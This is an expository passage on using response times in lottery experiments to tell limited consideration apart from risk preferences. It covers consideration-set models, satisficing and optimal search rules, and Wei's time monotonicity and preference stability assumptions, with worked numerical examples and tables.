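# Response times as evidence about attention and stopping rules in lottery experiments

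## Why choices alone do not show what people considered

Economists who study decisions under risk usually ask people to choose among lotteries, which are lists of possible payments and their probabilities. In a typical experiment, a person sees two or more lotteries on a screen, picks one and earns whatever it pays out. Researchers use many such choices to infer how much risk people are willing to take, normally assuming that everyone looked at every lottery on offer. Some people do not, so their choices depend on which lotteries they noticed as well as which they prefer.

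One way to separate the two is to look at how long each person took to choose. Psychologists have long timed decisions, and economists have more recently built models of people who overlook some of their options. The work described here combines response times with such models.

### One task, two explanations

Suppose a task has only two lotteries. The riskier one pays 50 tokens or nothing, and the safer one pays 30 tokens or 10. In each lottery, the two outcomes are equally likely.

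These two lotteries make up the *menu*, the options a person can choose from. A person's *preference order* ranks the options from best to worst, so two orders are possible here. The *consideration set* contains the options the person takes into account. If it includes the whole menu, economists call this *full consideration*. A *stopping rule* determines when the person stops searching. For example, one person might read everything before deciding, while another takes the first lottery that seems good enough. The *response time* is the time from when the menu appears to when the choice is recorded. An experimenter observes the menu, the choice and, if the software recorded it, the response time, but not the preference order, the consideration set or the stopping rule.

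If 70% of people choose the safe lottery, it may be that 70% prefer it, or that everyone would prefer the risky lottery but 70% never looked at it.

Many combinations of attention and preference can produce the same share of risky choices. Suppose everyone sees the safe lottery, a share φ of people also see the risky one, and a share F would rank the risky one first, whether or not they saw it. If seeing the risky lottery is independent of preferring it, the share choosing it is φ × F. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019) start from this formula in their study of insurance purchases, *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*. The observed share is 0.30, which could come from full attention with 30% preferring the risky lottery, 60% attention with 50% preferring it, or 30% attention with everyone preferring it. A larger sample would estimate the product more precisely but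 leave φ and F as uncertain as before.

Tastes really can differ here, and expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, gives a reason. Each payment x has some utility u(x) for the person, the value of a lottery is the average of those utilities weighted by their probabilities, and the person takes the lottery with the higher value. If utility rises ever less steeply with money, a lottery with widely spread payments loses value against a more compact one. Researchers often describe the curve with a single number, σ, in a formula called constant relative risk aversion:

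u(x) = x^(1−σ) / (1−σ), with u(x) = ln x when σ = 1.

Positive values of σ mean risk aversion, and negative values mean a liking for risk. A person with σ = 0 cares only about the average payment and takes the risky lottery, which averages 25 tokens against 20 for the safe one. With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 2√x. The risky lottery is then worth 7.07 and the safe one 8.64, equivalent to 12.5 and about 18.7 tokens in cash for this person. Wei (2022), who takes this pair from a larger experimental menu, calculates in *Random Attention Span* that the ranking flips at a σ of roughly 0.27. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) inferred risk aversion from where subjects switched to the riskier lottery in a series of paired choices. They found that at ordinary laboratory stakes most people were risk averse and few were risk loving.

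A researcher who assumes that participants considered every lottery will therefore conclude that 70% of them have a σ above 0.27. If these people all prefer the risky lottery, none has a σ above 0.27, and the researcher has mistaken inattention for risk aversion. Highlighting the risky lottery would reveal the error, because everyone who had missed it would switch to it, while those who had seen and rejected it would not.

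### The two-stage model

In most economic models of limited attention, a person first considers some of the available options, called the consideration set, and then chooses the one they prefer most. People in these models make mistakes only when they fail to consider an option they would have preferred.

In this general form, the model is compatible with anything people might do. *Bounded Rationality I*, a set of lecture notes (Dean, 2022), shows this by assuming that people are indifferent among all the options and considered only what they chose. In the lottery task, 70% may have seen only the safe lottery and 30% only the risky one, in which case their choices would give no information about their tastes. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) proves that the model is just as unrestrictive for populations whose tastes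 differ. Any pattern of choice frequencies, over any collection of menus, fits some mixture of preference orders and consideration sets, even if what people notice is independent of what they like.

Dean names two remedies, which are to restrict how consideration sets form or to collect richer data than choices.

The simplest restriction comes from Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. Each option a has its own fixed probability γ(a) of being noticed, and noticing one option makes it neither more nor less likely that the person notices another. There is a single preference order. There is also a *default*, which a person receives without making an active choice (walking out of the shop, say), and a person who notices nothing ends up with it. To choose a, a person must notice a and miss everything better, so the probability of choosing a is

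p(a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b on the menu that ranks above a.

With two lotteries this is short enough to work by hand. Suppose the risky lottery ranks first. People choose it whenever they notice it, with probability γ(risky). They choose the safe one when they notice it and miss the risky one, with probability γ(safe) × (1 − γ(risky)), and they fall back on the default with probability (1 − γ(safe)) × (1 − γ(risky)). If the safe lottery ranks first, the two lotteries swap places in the formulas. Suppose now that 70% choose the safe lottery, 20% the risky one and 10% end up with the default. Both rankings fit, each with its own pair of noticing probabilities:

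| | Everyone ranks the risky lottery first | Everyone ranks the safe lottery first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of noticing the risky lottery | 20% | 66.7% |
| Probability of noticing the safe lottery | 87.5% | 70% |
| Choices with both on the menu: safe / risky / default | 70% / 20% / 10% | 70% / 20% / 10% |
| Share choosing the safe lottery when it is offered alone | 87.5% | 70% |
| Share choosing the risky lottery when it is offered alone | 20% | 66.7% |

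So even a model this strict cannot recover people's preferences from one menu of two lotteries. The last two rows show how removing the risky lottery reveals them: the share choosing the safe one rises to 87.5% if people prefer the risky lottery and stays at 70% if they prefer the safe one. In general, removing an option raises the choice frequency of the options ranked below it and does not change it for those ranked above. Manzini and Mariotti proved that this pattern, observed across every possible menu, determines both the preference order and the probability of noticing each option.

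Inferring attention from choices in this way depends heavily on the default. In many lottery experiments people must pick something, and Manzini and Mariotti also considered a version of their model for that case, in which a person who notices nothing keeps looking until they notice something. A lottery offered alone is then chosen 100% of the time, whatever its chance of being noticed, so the researcher learns nothing by removing one lottery from a menu of two. The 70–30 split from the original task fits a population that ranks the risky lottery first but notices it only 23% of the time on each look, compared with 70% for the safe one. It fits equally well if everyone ranks the safe lottery first and notices it 58% of the time on each look, compared with 60% for the risky one.

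Independence is also a strong assumption. A long menu may leave less attention for each item, or a striking option may draw attention away from its neighbours. Manzini and Mariotti defended fixed probabilities partly with evidence from consumer brands, where membership of the consideration set seemed at most weakly correlated across products. They also objected to dropping the restriction altogether, because if noticing probabilities can vary freely from menu to menu, every preference order fits every data set in which each option has some chance of being chosen.

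### Varying the menu

Researchers usually separate taste from attention by comparing choices across menus. Aguiar and colleagues did this in a large online experiment, later published as *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023). They collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people, used every menu that could be formed from their lotteries, and included a poor default. They also varied how hard the lotteries were to understand by making people solve a simple cognitive task to work out what each one paid.

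When the researchers pooled all difficulty levels, they could reject the hypothesis that everyone considered the whole menu and chose by a personal ranking. They could not reject a two-stage model with differing tastes in which some consideration sets are more likely than others. By that model's estimates, limited consideration may have led 24% of people in the hardest version, and about 4% in the easiest, to make a worse choice than they could have. Manzini and Mariotti's independent version, extended to allow differing tastes, passed the test at the highest difficulty but failed at the other two. People thus overlook options often enough to distort estimates of their tastes, at least when reading the options takes work, and the most convenient description of how they overlook them is often wrong.

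Varying menus on this scale requires many participants, because five lotteries form 31 different menus and each needs enough people to yield reliable frequencies. If researchers skip some menus, a model may fit the observed ones and fail on the rest. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) replaces specific formulas for attention with a looser condition on how attention changes as menus grow. Its method therefore needs only part of the full collection of menus, but it still needs some variation.

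Outside the laboratory, even variation in menus is scarce. Wei points out that firms find it costly to change what they offer often, and that some major products are always available, so nobody observes what buyers would do without them. When menus do differ, people may have ended up with them for reasons connected to their tastes. For example, a cautious saver may go to a bank that sells only low-risk products, and her choice there is a poor guide to what an average person would choose from the same list. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) treats this as a problem that comes before any question of attention, because the analyst observes only how the people who ended up with a menu chose from it, not how the whole population would.

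Barseghyan and colleagues take another approach, keeping the list of options fixed while terms such as price vary. In the lottery task, a researcher could raise the top prize of the risky lottery until everyone who notices it wants it. If the share choosing it climbs from 30% and levels off at 60%, then 60% notice it, and half of all people must have preferred it at the original prize. This calculation assumes that the larger prize does not itself make more people look, which is doubtful for a number printed on a screen. In its simplest form, it also assumes that cautious and bold people notice the risky lottery equally often. Barseghyan and colleagues relax both assumptions in particular cases, but they then need other conditions on the data.

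### What a response time might add

Researchers can use response times without adding a second menu or changing the prizes. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, observe that even experiments designed for other purposes have time stamps from which researchers can recover response times, and Wei notes that most online shopping platforms store them with the purchases. Response times also count as richer data in Dean's sense, because they let researchers replace a single choice frequency with several from the same menu, grouped by how long people took to choose.

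Response times might help explain the 70% figure. Suppose 90% of the faster half of people choose the safe lottery and 50% of the slower half do. Wei's approach would explain the gap using time monotonicity, the assumption that people who stop later are less likely to have considered only options from any given part of the menu. It may then be that everyone prefers the risky lottery, but only 10% of the faster half and 50% of the slower half noticed it.

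The same numbers could also arise if everybody considered both lotteries. In that case, people with a clear favourite, usually the safe lottery, answered fast, while people who found the two about equally good took longer and split evenly. Cooper, Krajbich and Noussair (2019), in *Choice-Process Data in Experimental Economics*, warn for this reason that the interpretation of response times is "far from straightforward". A long response time may reflect careful deliberation, options that are close in value, or options that are hard to understand.

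Response times might therefore help show both how much of the menu a person had considered when they chose and why they stopped then. Choices alone are little help with either. Suppose a person goes through the lotteries in a fixed order and takes the first that is good enough. Dean shows that this person chooses exactly as if maximising a preference order that ranks the good-enough options first, in the order of search. If the order of search can change from menu to menu, the same rule can account for any choices. Someone who takes the safe lottery after four seconds may have found it good enough and never read the other, or may have read both and found the decision easy. Whether the response time can distinguish these cases depends on what each stopping rule implies about response times.

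## What different stopping rules predict about times and choices

Suppose a menu has five lotteries, A to E, which everyone who reads them values at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens. People don't know what a lottery is worth until they read it. They read one lottery at a time, spend five seconds on each, and are equally likely to read them in any order. A response time of 15 seconds then means that the person read three lotteries. Real people read at different speeds and may hesitate between lotteries of similar value, but ignoring this makes it easier to see what each stopping rule predicts.

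With full consideration there is little to see. Everyone takes 25 seconds and chooses A.

### Reading a set number of lotteries

A person might instead decide in advance to read m lotteries and choose the best of them. Anyone who reads A chooses it, which happens with probability m/5. The other shares can be found by counting the possible sets of m lotteries. When m = 2, for example, A is the best lottery in four of the ten possible pairs, B in three, C in two and D in one.

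| Lotteries read | Response time | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 15 seconds | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slower choices are therefore better. B's share rises at first and then falls, so a lottery whose share rises between 5 and 10 seconds need not be the best. These patterns depend on people choosing different values of m, because if everyone read three lotteries, everyone would finish at 15 seconds.

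A person who sets a time limit and takes the best lottery found by then behaves the same way. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, call this limit a reservation time.

If everyone reads in the same order, the response time also shows which lotteries they read. Wei gives the example of a list that people read from the top, so everyone who stops after two items has seen the same two. If the list runs D, A, E, C, B, people who stop after five seconds choose D and everyone else chooses A. Slower choices are still never worse, but all the improvement comes at the second lottery.

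### Taking the first lottery that is good enough

In 1955 the economist Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed that people often examine options in sequence and take the first one that reaches a threshold, which he called an aspiration level. He later named this *satisficing*. If no option reaches the threshold, the person reads the whole menu and, in the usual version of the model, takes the best option.

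Suppose the threshold is 35 tokens, so only A and B are acceptable. The first lottery a person reads is acceptable with probability 2/5, or 0.4. The person stops at the second if the first was unacceptable and the second is acceptable, which has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3. The same reasoning gives 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. Nobody needs to read a fifth, because only three lotteries are unacceptable.

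At each of these points, half of those who stop choose A and half choose B. Someone who stops at the fourth lottery has already read C, D and E, and the fourth is equally likely to be A or B. The slowest people read four times as many lotteries as the fastest because A and B happened to come last in their order, and they choose no better. The lotteries they read earlier don't affect whether they choose A or B.

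Choices do improve as the threshold rises. When only one lottery is acceptable, people read three on average and always choose A. When two are acceptable, they read two on average and choose A half the time, and when three are acceptable, they read 1.5 and choose A a third of the time. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note more generally in *Satisficing* that the aspiration level governs how long people search and how good an option they find. A group with higher standards is thus slower and chooses better than a group with lower standards, even though the slow members within each group choose no better than the fast ones.

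Satisficing produces random choices even when a person's tastes are fixed, because the order of search varies. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, show that this randomness occurs only among acceptable options. The person takes the first acceptable option they find, even if another is better. If no option is acceptable, they look at every option and always pick the best.

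Without limits on the order of search, satisficing still fits any choices, because every option may be acceptable and people may come across each one first as often as they choose it. Response times can rule out this explanation in the five-lottery example, since everyone would stop after five seconds if every lottery were acceptable. They can also distinguish satisficing from full consideration when only A is acceptable. Everyone chooses A under both rules, but with satisficing a fifth of people finish at each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds, while with full consideration everyone finishes at 25.

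The equal split between A and B at every stopping point depends on all orders being equally likely. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean illustrate their model with a menu of three options, two of which, x and y, are acceptable. People read x first with probability 1/4 and y first with probability 3/8. Otherwise they start with the unacceptable option and go on to x (overall probability 1/8) or y (overall probability 1/4). Overall, x is chosen 3/8 of the time, but its share is 40% among people who stop at the first option and 33% among those who stop at the second. If x is the better of the two, slower choices are slightly worse on average, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

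Differences in taste complicate the prediction further. Kashaev and Aguiar point out that under satisficing, what people consider depends on what they like, because they stop searching once they find an option they like. Suppose half the population is cautious and finds three of the five lotteries acceptable, while the other half is bold and accepts only one. Cautious people then make up 75% of those who stop after one lottery, 60% after two, 33% after three and none after that. A researcher would see bolder choices at longer response times only because cautious people finish sooner.

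### Choosing the threshold to suit the cost of reading

Satisficing can also be the best thing to do. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a person facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a cost of opening it. The person may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far. Weitzman showed that each box can be summarised by one number, its reservation value r. If there is no discounting of later rewards, r solves

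c = E[max(x − r, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is the reward inside and E stands for the expected value. A person already holding a reward of r would gain just enough from opening the box, on average, to cover the cost. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

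Now suppose the boxes are lotteries. Before reading, the person thinks that any lottery is equally likely to be worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, whatever the others are worth, and finds reading one as unpleasant as losing 4 tokens. The reservation value is 35, because someone who already has a lottery worth 35 would gain 5 tokens with probability 1/5 and 15 tokens with probability 1/5 by reading another. The average gain is 4 tokens, which just offsets the unpleasantness of reading. All five lotteries look the same in advance, so they all have this reservation value, and the best policy is to satisfice with a constant threshold of 35. This policy produces the same times and choices as in the previous example. If reading is only as unpleasant as losing 1 token, the threshold rises to 45 and the person keeps reading until they find A.

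Caplin and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for people who may need several attempts to understand an option. If each period of reading succeeds with probability q and costs κ, the effective cost per option is κ/q. A cost of 2 tokens and a success rate of one half therefore give the same threshold of 35. Response time measures attention less precisely in this case, because someone who chooses after three periods may have understood one, two or three lotteries.

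In their model, the best threshold does not depend on the number of options in the menu. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, instead let the threshold differ from menu to menu, which allows patterns of choice that no fixed distribution of rankings could produce. A threshold that varies in this way is harder to infer by comparing menus.

The predictions change if people can tell the lotteries apart before reading them. Suppose the screen shows prizes of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens, and the small print shows whether each lottery pays its prize or nothing, with equal probability. If reading the small print of a lottery costs 2 tokens, the reservation values are 46, 36, 26, 16 and 6. The person starts with the largest prize, works down and takes the first lottery that pays. Over many such menus, people who stop after one reading get 50 tokens, those who stop after two get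 40, and so on. Slower choices are worse even though everyone searches as well as possible. Weitzman notes this decline in what people accept and says it occurs because they try the best prospects first.

It is sometimes best to try a less valuable prospect first. In Weitzman's example, a firm could develop either or both of two technologies. One will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability, and the other will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky technology costs more, takes longer and is worth less on average. The firm should still try it first, because a success would end the search and the other technology would still be available after a failure. Likewise, people who choose quickly may have read mainly the lotteries with a small chance of being excellent.

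Weitzman warned that this simple policy depends heavily on its assumptions, which leave out risk aversion and learning from one box about the next. A person who learns while reading that the lotteries are worse than expected would have reason to lower the threshold.

### Thresholds that fall or rise

Simon suggested that, over a series of choices, aspirations rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they do not. Within a single search, anyone still looking has yet to find a satisfactory option, so his principle suggests that the threshold falls as the search continues. Artinger and colleagues describe used-car dealers who do something similar, starting with a high asking price and lowering it at fixed intervals until the car sells.

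Caplin and colleagues show that a falling threshold can be optimal when later search is less likely to count, for example because the experimenter may already have fixed the person's payment. The effective cost of reading another lottery is then its actual cost divided by the probability that the reading will count. Suppose reading a lottery costs 1 token, and the probability that the next reading counts is 1 after the first lottery, 1/3 after the second and 1/7 after the third. The threshold falls from 45 to 37.5 and then to about 28, so the person accepts only A at first, then A or B, and then A, B or C.

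One person in five reads A first and stops. Half of all people stop after the second lottery, and 40% of them choose A while 60% choose B. The remaining 30%, whose first two lotteries were among C, D and E, stop after the third, when A, B and C are equally likely to be the best they have seen. The share choosing A therefore falls from 100% to 40% and then to 33%, because people who stop later accept a lower standard.

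Choices get worse only while the threshold is falling. If it drops once, after the first lottery, and people accept A or B from then on, the share choosing A falls from 100% to 40% at the second lottery, then rises to 50%. It is lowest at the second lottery because some people return to a B they had just turned down. Quality can also decline without a threshold in models of evidence accumulation, where a person compares noisy impressions of the options' values until one option seems clearly better.

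A rising threshold has the opposite effect. If people accept A, B or C at the first lottery, A or B at the second and only A after that, A's share rises from 33% to 50% and then to 100%. But someone seems to have little reason to become fussier after a run of bad lotteries. The same pattern more plausibly arises because thresholds differ between people but stay constant for each person. Suppose half accept A or B and half accept only A. The stricter half takes longer on average, so it makes up a third of those who stop at the first lottery, half at the third and all at the fifth. A's share therefore rises from 67% to 100%.

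In his version of satisficing, Wei assumes that people who stop later tend to have higher thresholds. This follows when people differ in how strict they are, but thresholds that fall over time push the other way. If both are present, slower choices could be better, worse or no different.

### Rules that leave the same traces

The table shows the share choosing A among people who stop after each number of lotteries. A dash means that nobody stops there.

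| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slower choices are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | – | – | – | – | 100% | Not observed |
| Read a set number, which differs between people | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Better |
| Satisfice, same constant threshold for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | No better |
| Satisfice, constant thresholds that differ between people | 67% | 70% | 75% | 83% | 100% | Better |
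| Satisfice, rising threshold | 33% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Better |
| Satisfice, falling threshold | 100% | 40% | 33% | – | – | Worse |
| Search optimally, lotteries look alike | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | No better |
| Search optimally, prizes visible in advance | 50 tokens | 40 tokens | 30 tokens | 20 tokens | 10 tokens or nothing | Worse |

Even perfectly measured response times cannot distinguish some of these rules. When lotteries look alike before being read, optimal search is the same as satisficing with a constant threshold. A satisficer who finds no acceptable lottery also reads all of them, as does someone who planned to read them all.

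A researcher could tell other rules apart if she knew how many lotteries people had read at each response time, but usually she observes only the times. If everyone reads three lotteries at their own speed, for instance, 60% of both fast and slow people choose A. Satisficing with a constant threshold also keeps the share choosing A the same across response times, but in this example the times reflect only reading speed.

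Choices that improve with time are just as ambiguous. Suppose 67% of the fastest group choose A. If people read a set number of lotteries and take the best, this group must have read 3.3 on average, because the share choosing A is the average number read divided by five. If they satisfice with different thresholds, as in the table, they may have read only one. A researcher who assumes the wrong rule can be right that slower people read more but badly wrong about how much the fastest group read.

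Falling quality likewise fits both a falling threshold and an optimal search that starts with the best prospects.

A record of which lotteries people read, and in what order, would settle many of these cases. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, notes that a satisficer always chooses the last option inspected, unless the search covered the whole menu, and is less likely to continue after seeing something good. People who read a set number of options often go back to an earlier one, and what they have seen doesn't affect whether they continue. De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search*, found both signs of a set number in online shoppers' browsing records, and so favoured that model over the standard model of one-by-one search.

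## The time monotonicity assumption

Different stopping rules can produce the same response times and choices, so Wei does not assume any particular rule. His *random attention span* model covers only what people had considered by the time they chose, and it restricts how this can differ between faster and slower people.

### The model

Everyone faces the same menu, S, and picks the best option they considered, as in the two-stage model. Wei describes the data by π(a | t), the share of people with response time t who choose option a. In the earlier two-lottery example, π(safe | t) is 0.9 for the faster half of people and 0.5 for the slower half.

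These shares depend on two things that the researcher does not observe. One is p(≻), the share of the population with the preference order ≻. The other is the *attention rule*, μ(A | t, ≻), which is the probability that someone with this order and response time considered exactly the options in the set A. A person who considered both lotteries counts towards μ({safe, risky}) but not towards μ({safe}). Everyone considers at least one option, so the probabilities add up to one. The model is then

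π(a | t) = Σ p(≻) × [the sum of μ(A | t, ≻) over every set A in which a ranks first],

where Σ adds up over all preference orders. In words, take the people with a given order, find how often a was the best option they considered, and average the results over all orders according to how common each one is. Because μ depends on ≻, cautious and bold people may look at different lotteries.

Without further restrictions, attention alone can still explain any data, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out. Wei therefore adds two assumptions, one about attention and one about preferences.

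### Accumulated attention

The assumption about attention uses *accumulated attention*, the probability that a person considered nothing outside a given set A:

α(A | t, ≻) = the sum of μ(B | t, ≻) over every set B that lies inside A, including A itself.

For example, accumulated attention on {a, b} is the probability of considering only a, plus that of considering only b, plus that of considering both and nothing else. *Time monotonicity* is the assumption that, for any response times t < t′ and any set A smaller than the whole menu,

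α(A | t, ≻) ≥ α(A | t′, ≻).

Under time monotonicity, among people with the same preference order, those who took longer are no more likely to have considered only options in any given part of the menu. For the whole menu, accumulated attention is always 1, because nobody can consider options outside it.

People who read a set number of the five lotteries A to E in random order satisfy this assumption. The probability that they read only lotteries from C, D and E is 60% if they read one, 30% if they read two, 10% if they read three and zero if they read four or five.

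Time monotonicity can fail even when no single option becomes less likely to be considered. Wei shows this with three options, a, b and c. Half of the faster people consider only a, and the other half consider b and c. Among the slower people, half consider a and b, and the other half consider only c. In both groups, half the people consider each option. But the share who consider only c, and therefore the accumulated attention on {c}, rises from 0 to 0.5, which violates time monotonicity. If everyone ranks a first and c last, half of the slower people choose the worst option, which none of the faster people choose.

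Wei's explanation is that people who had considered b and c together forgot b. Time monotonicity rules out this forgetting, but not all forgetting. Suppose instead that half of the slower people consider a and b, and the other half consider a and c. Again, nobody still considers b and c together, so anyone who once did has forgotten one of them. Yet accumulated attention falls from 0.5 to 0 on both {a} and {b, c}, and is unchanged on every other part of the menu. Time monotonicity holds because the people who forgot b or c have also noticed a.

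### Preference stability

Time monotonicity compares people with the same preference order, but a researcher sees the choices of people with different orders mixed together. Wei therefore also assumes *preference stability*, which means that the mix is the same at every response time:

p(≻ | t) = p(≻) for every preference order ≻ and response time t.

If 40% of the population would rank the risky lottery first, then so would 40% of the fastest people and 40% of the slowest.

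Neither assumption restricts choices by itself. Preference stability alone allows any choices, because everyone may have considered only what they chose. Time monotonicity alone does too, because everyone may have considered the whole menu, and the faster and slower groups may have different tastes. Kashaev and Aguiar prove a similar result for choices from several menus, where stability means that the mix of preference orders does not depend on the menu. Stability and their condition on attention together rule out some data, but neither does so alone.

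An example with two lotteries shows how Wei's assumptions work together. Suppose 10% of the fastest third of people choose the risky lottery, as do 50% of the middle third and 10% of the slowest third. By time monotonicity, people who prefer the safe lottery become no more likely to choose the risky one as response time increases, because they choose it only when they haven't noticed the safe one. The increase of 40 percentage points from the fastest third to the middle third must therefore come from people who prefer the risky lottery and have noticed it, so such people make up at least 40% of the middle third. Under the two assumptions, they must also make up at least 40% of the slowest third, but only 10% of that third choose the risky lottery. At least one of the assumptions is therefore false, or some people did not choose the best option they considered.

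### Processes that satisfy time monotonicity

Wei's example of a list that everyone reads from the top satisfies the assumption. If people read a, b and c in turn, one per period, accumulated attention on {a} is 1 among those who stop in the first period and 0 among those who stop later. Accumulated attention on {a, b} is 1 among those who stop in either of the first two periods and 0 among those who stop in the third.

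The probability of considering exactly a and b, by contrast, rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so Wei restricts accumulated attention rather than the probability of each set. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) can restrict each set separately because it compares menus. In that model, removing other options from the menu never makes people less likely to consider a given set, since fewer sets then compete for their attention.

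Time monotonicity allows people to read different numbers of options in the same time. *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (2020) describes a person who reads the first k options on a list, where k is random, and chooses among them. If researchers also recorded response times, time monotonicity would hold as long as slower people tended to read further, meaning that for every k, the share of people who read at most k options did not rise with response time.

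Wei's next example extends Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which people notice each option independently of the others. He lets the probability of noticing an option, γ, depend on response time and preference order. A person stays within A by noticing nothing outside it, so

α(A | t, ≻) = the product of (1 − γ(b | t, ≻)) over every option b outside A.

If every γ rises with response time, the product falls. For example, if the probability of noticing each option is 50% among faster respondents and 80% among slower ones, the probability of missing both b and c falls from 25% to 4%.

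However, the product includes people who notice nothing, whom Wei excludes from the model. The argument works if there is a default that everyone considers, as he assumes when estimating preferences. It can fail if people who have noticed nothing keep looking until they notice something. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of noticing the safe lottery on each look, while the chance of noticing the risky one is 10% for faster people and 90% for slower people. Then 9% of the faster people and 47% of the slower people end up considering only the risky lottery. Accumulated attention on the risky lottery rises, even though neither lottery has become harder to notice.

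Wei also adapts the satisficing model of Aguiar and colleagues, which has a random search order and a fixed threshold and does not use response times. He assumes that people who stop later tend to have higher thresholds, meaning that the share of people with thresholds above any given level never falls as response time increases. He also assumes that the different search orders are equally common at every response time.

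Suppose people are equally likely to read three lotteries in any order and stop at the first acceptable one. If the best two are acceptable, a person considers only those two when one of them comes first, which has probability 2/3. If only the best is acceptable, a person considers only the best two when the best comes first or straight after the second best, which has probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If none is acceptable, the person reads all three. Accumulated attention on the best two lotteries, the probability that a person considers nothing else, therefore falls from 67% to 50% to zero as the threshold rises. The same reasoning applies to any other part of the menu, because someone with a higher threshold reads at least as far down any order.

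In Wei's last example, options become salient over time. The mathematics resembles that of evidence accumulation, but the score that builds up determines whether a person considers an option, not whether they choose it. By time t, the score is v × t plus random noise with variance σ²t, where v is the *drift*, the average change in the score per unit of time. The person considers the option if its score at time t is at least τ, which has probability

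γ(t) = 1 − Φ((τ − v × t) / (σ√t)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Wei takes τ to be zero or positive and says that time monotonicity holds if τ never rises.

The assumption holds if the drift is zero or positive, but a negative drift can break it. With τ = 1, σ = 1 and drift v = −1, the probability of considering the option rises to 2.3% at t = 1 and then falls to 0.6% by t = 4. If τ is constant and v is negative, the probability starts to fall once t exceeds τ/|v|. A bright label that people learn to ignore might have this effect.

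With zero drift and a constant positive τ, the probability of considering the option keeps rising over time. But an individual's score may reach τ and then fall below it, so the person stops considering the option. Time monotonicity can therefore hold for a population even if some people's consideration sets shrink.

### Why growing consideration sets are not enough

Wei motivates time monotonicity with the example of an online shopper who sees one item and later sees others without forgetting the first. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) similarly describes a consideration set that grows by one option in each period of search. Both descriptions follow one person through a single search, whereas time monotonicity compares people who stopped early with others who stopped late. It can fail even if everyone's consideration set grows until they stop.

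The time monotonicity assumption would follow from growing consideration sets if when people stopped were unrelated to who they are or how their search is going. Suppose a buzzer sounds at a random time for each person, who must then choose at once. People who hear it after 10 seconds are on average like those who hear it after 5 seconds, except that they have had more time to read. They are therefore no more likely to have stayed within any given part of the menu.

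People usually decide for themselves when to stop. They may stop because they have found something good, and some read faster than others. Two constructed examples, neither of them Wei's, show that either of these can make time monotonicity fail.

In the first example, everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and finds A and B acceptable. Nine in ten people inspect A first, and the rest inspect C and then B. People who stop after one inspection have considered only A, so they choose it. People who stop after two have considered B and C, so they choose B. Nobody forgets anything, but accumulated attention on {B, C} rises from 0 to 1. A researcher who assumed time monotonicity and a shared ranking would conclude that B is better than A, because slower people choose it.

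Search orders need not be this extreme. In the menu Aguiar and colleagues use to illustrate satisficing, x and y are acceptable and a third option is not. Of the people who stop at the first option, 60% have read only y. Of those who stop at the second, 67% have read the unacceptable option and then y. If each inspection takes equally long, accumulated attention on y and the unacceptable option rises from 60% to 67% as response time increases.

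Time monotonicity holds if everyone has the same constant threshold and all search orders are equally likely, but it can fail if the threshold falls during the search. In the earlier example of a falling threshold, everyone who stopped after one lottery had read A, but 60% of those who stopped after two had not read it.

Wei's satisficing example doesn't cover the example in which slower people always choose B, even though it allows everyone to have the same threshold. The two differ in how response times arise. Wei starts with a response time, assumes a distribution of thresholds for the people who have it, and gives them the same mix of search orders as everyone else. At each response time, 90% of people would then have come across A first and 10% would have come across C and then B. Accumulated attention on {B, C} would be 10% at every response time, so time monotonicity would hold.

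But if response times come from the search itself, the mix of search orders must vary with response time, because people who come across A first stop after one inspection and people who come across C first always make a second. Wei assumes how thresholds vary with response time instead of deriving response times from the search, so he leaves out the connection between what people find and when they stop.

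A fixed list solves this problem. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold* (Kovach and Ülkü, 2020), a person draws a threshold at random, goes down a list and takes the first option that reaches the threshold, or nothing if none does. If every inspection takes equally long, people who stop after four options have considered everything that people who stop after two have. Time monotonicity then follows from the search, whatever the thresholds are.

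In the second constructed example, what people find has no effect on when they stop. Half the population reads all five lotteries in 5 seconds, and the other half reads two lotteries, picked at random, in 10 seconds. None of the faster people miss A, but 60% of the slower people do, so accumulated attention on the other four lotteries rises from zero to 60%. A fixed list would not help, because the slower people would still read only the first two lotteries.

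If everyone ranks the lotteries from A down to E, all of the faster people choose A. Among the slower people, 40% choose A, 30% choose B, 20% choose C and 10% choose D. A researcher who assumed time monotonicity and a shared ranking would have to conclude that A is worse than every lottery except possibly E. The same problem arises if some people are slow because they answered a message during the task.

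### When preference stability is plausible

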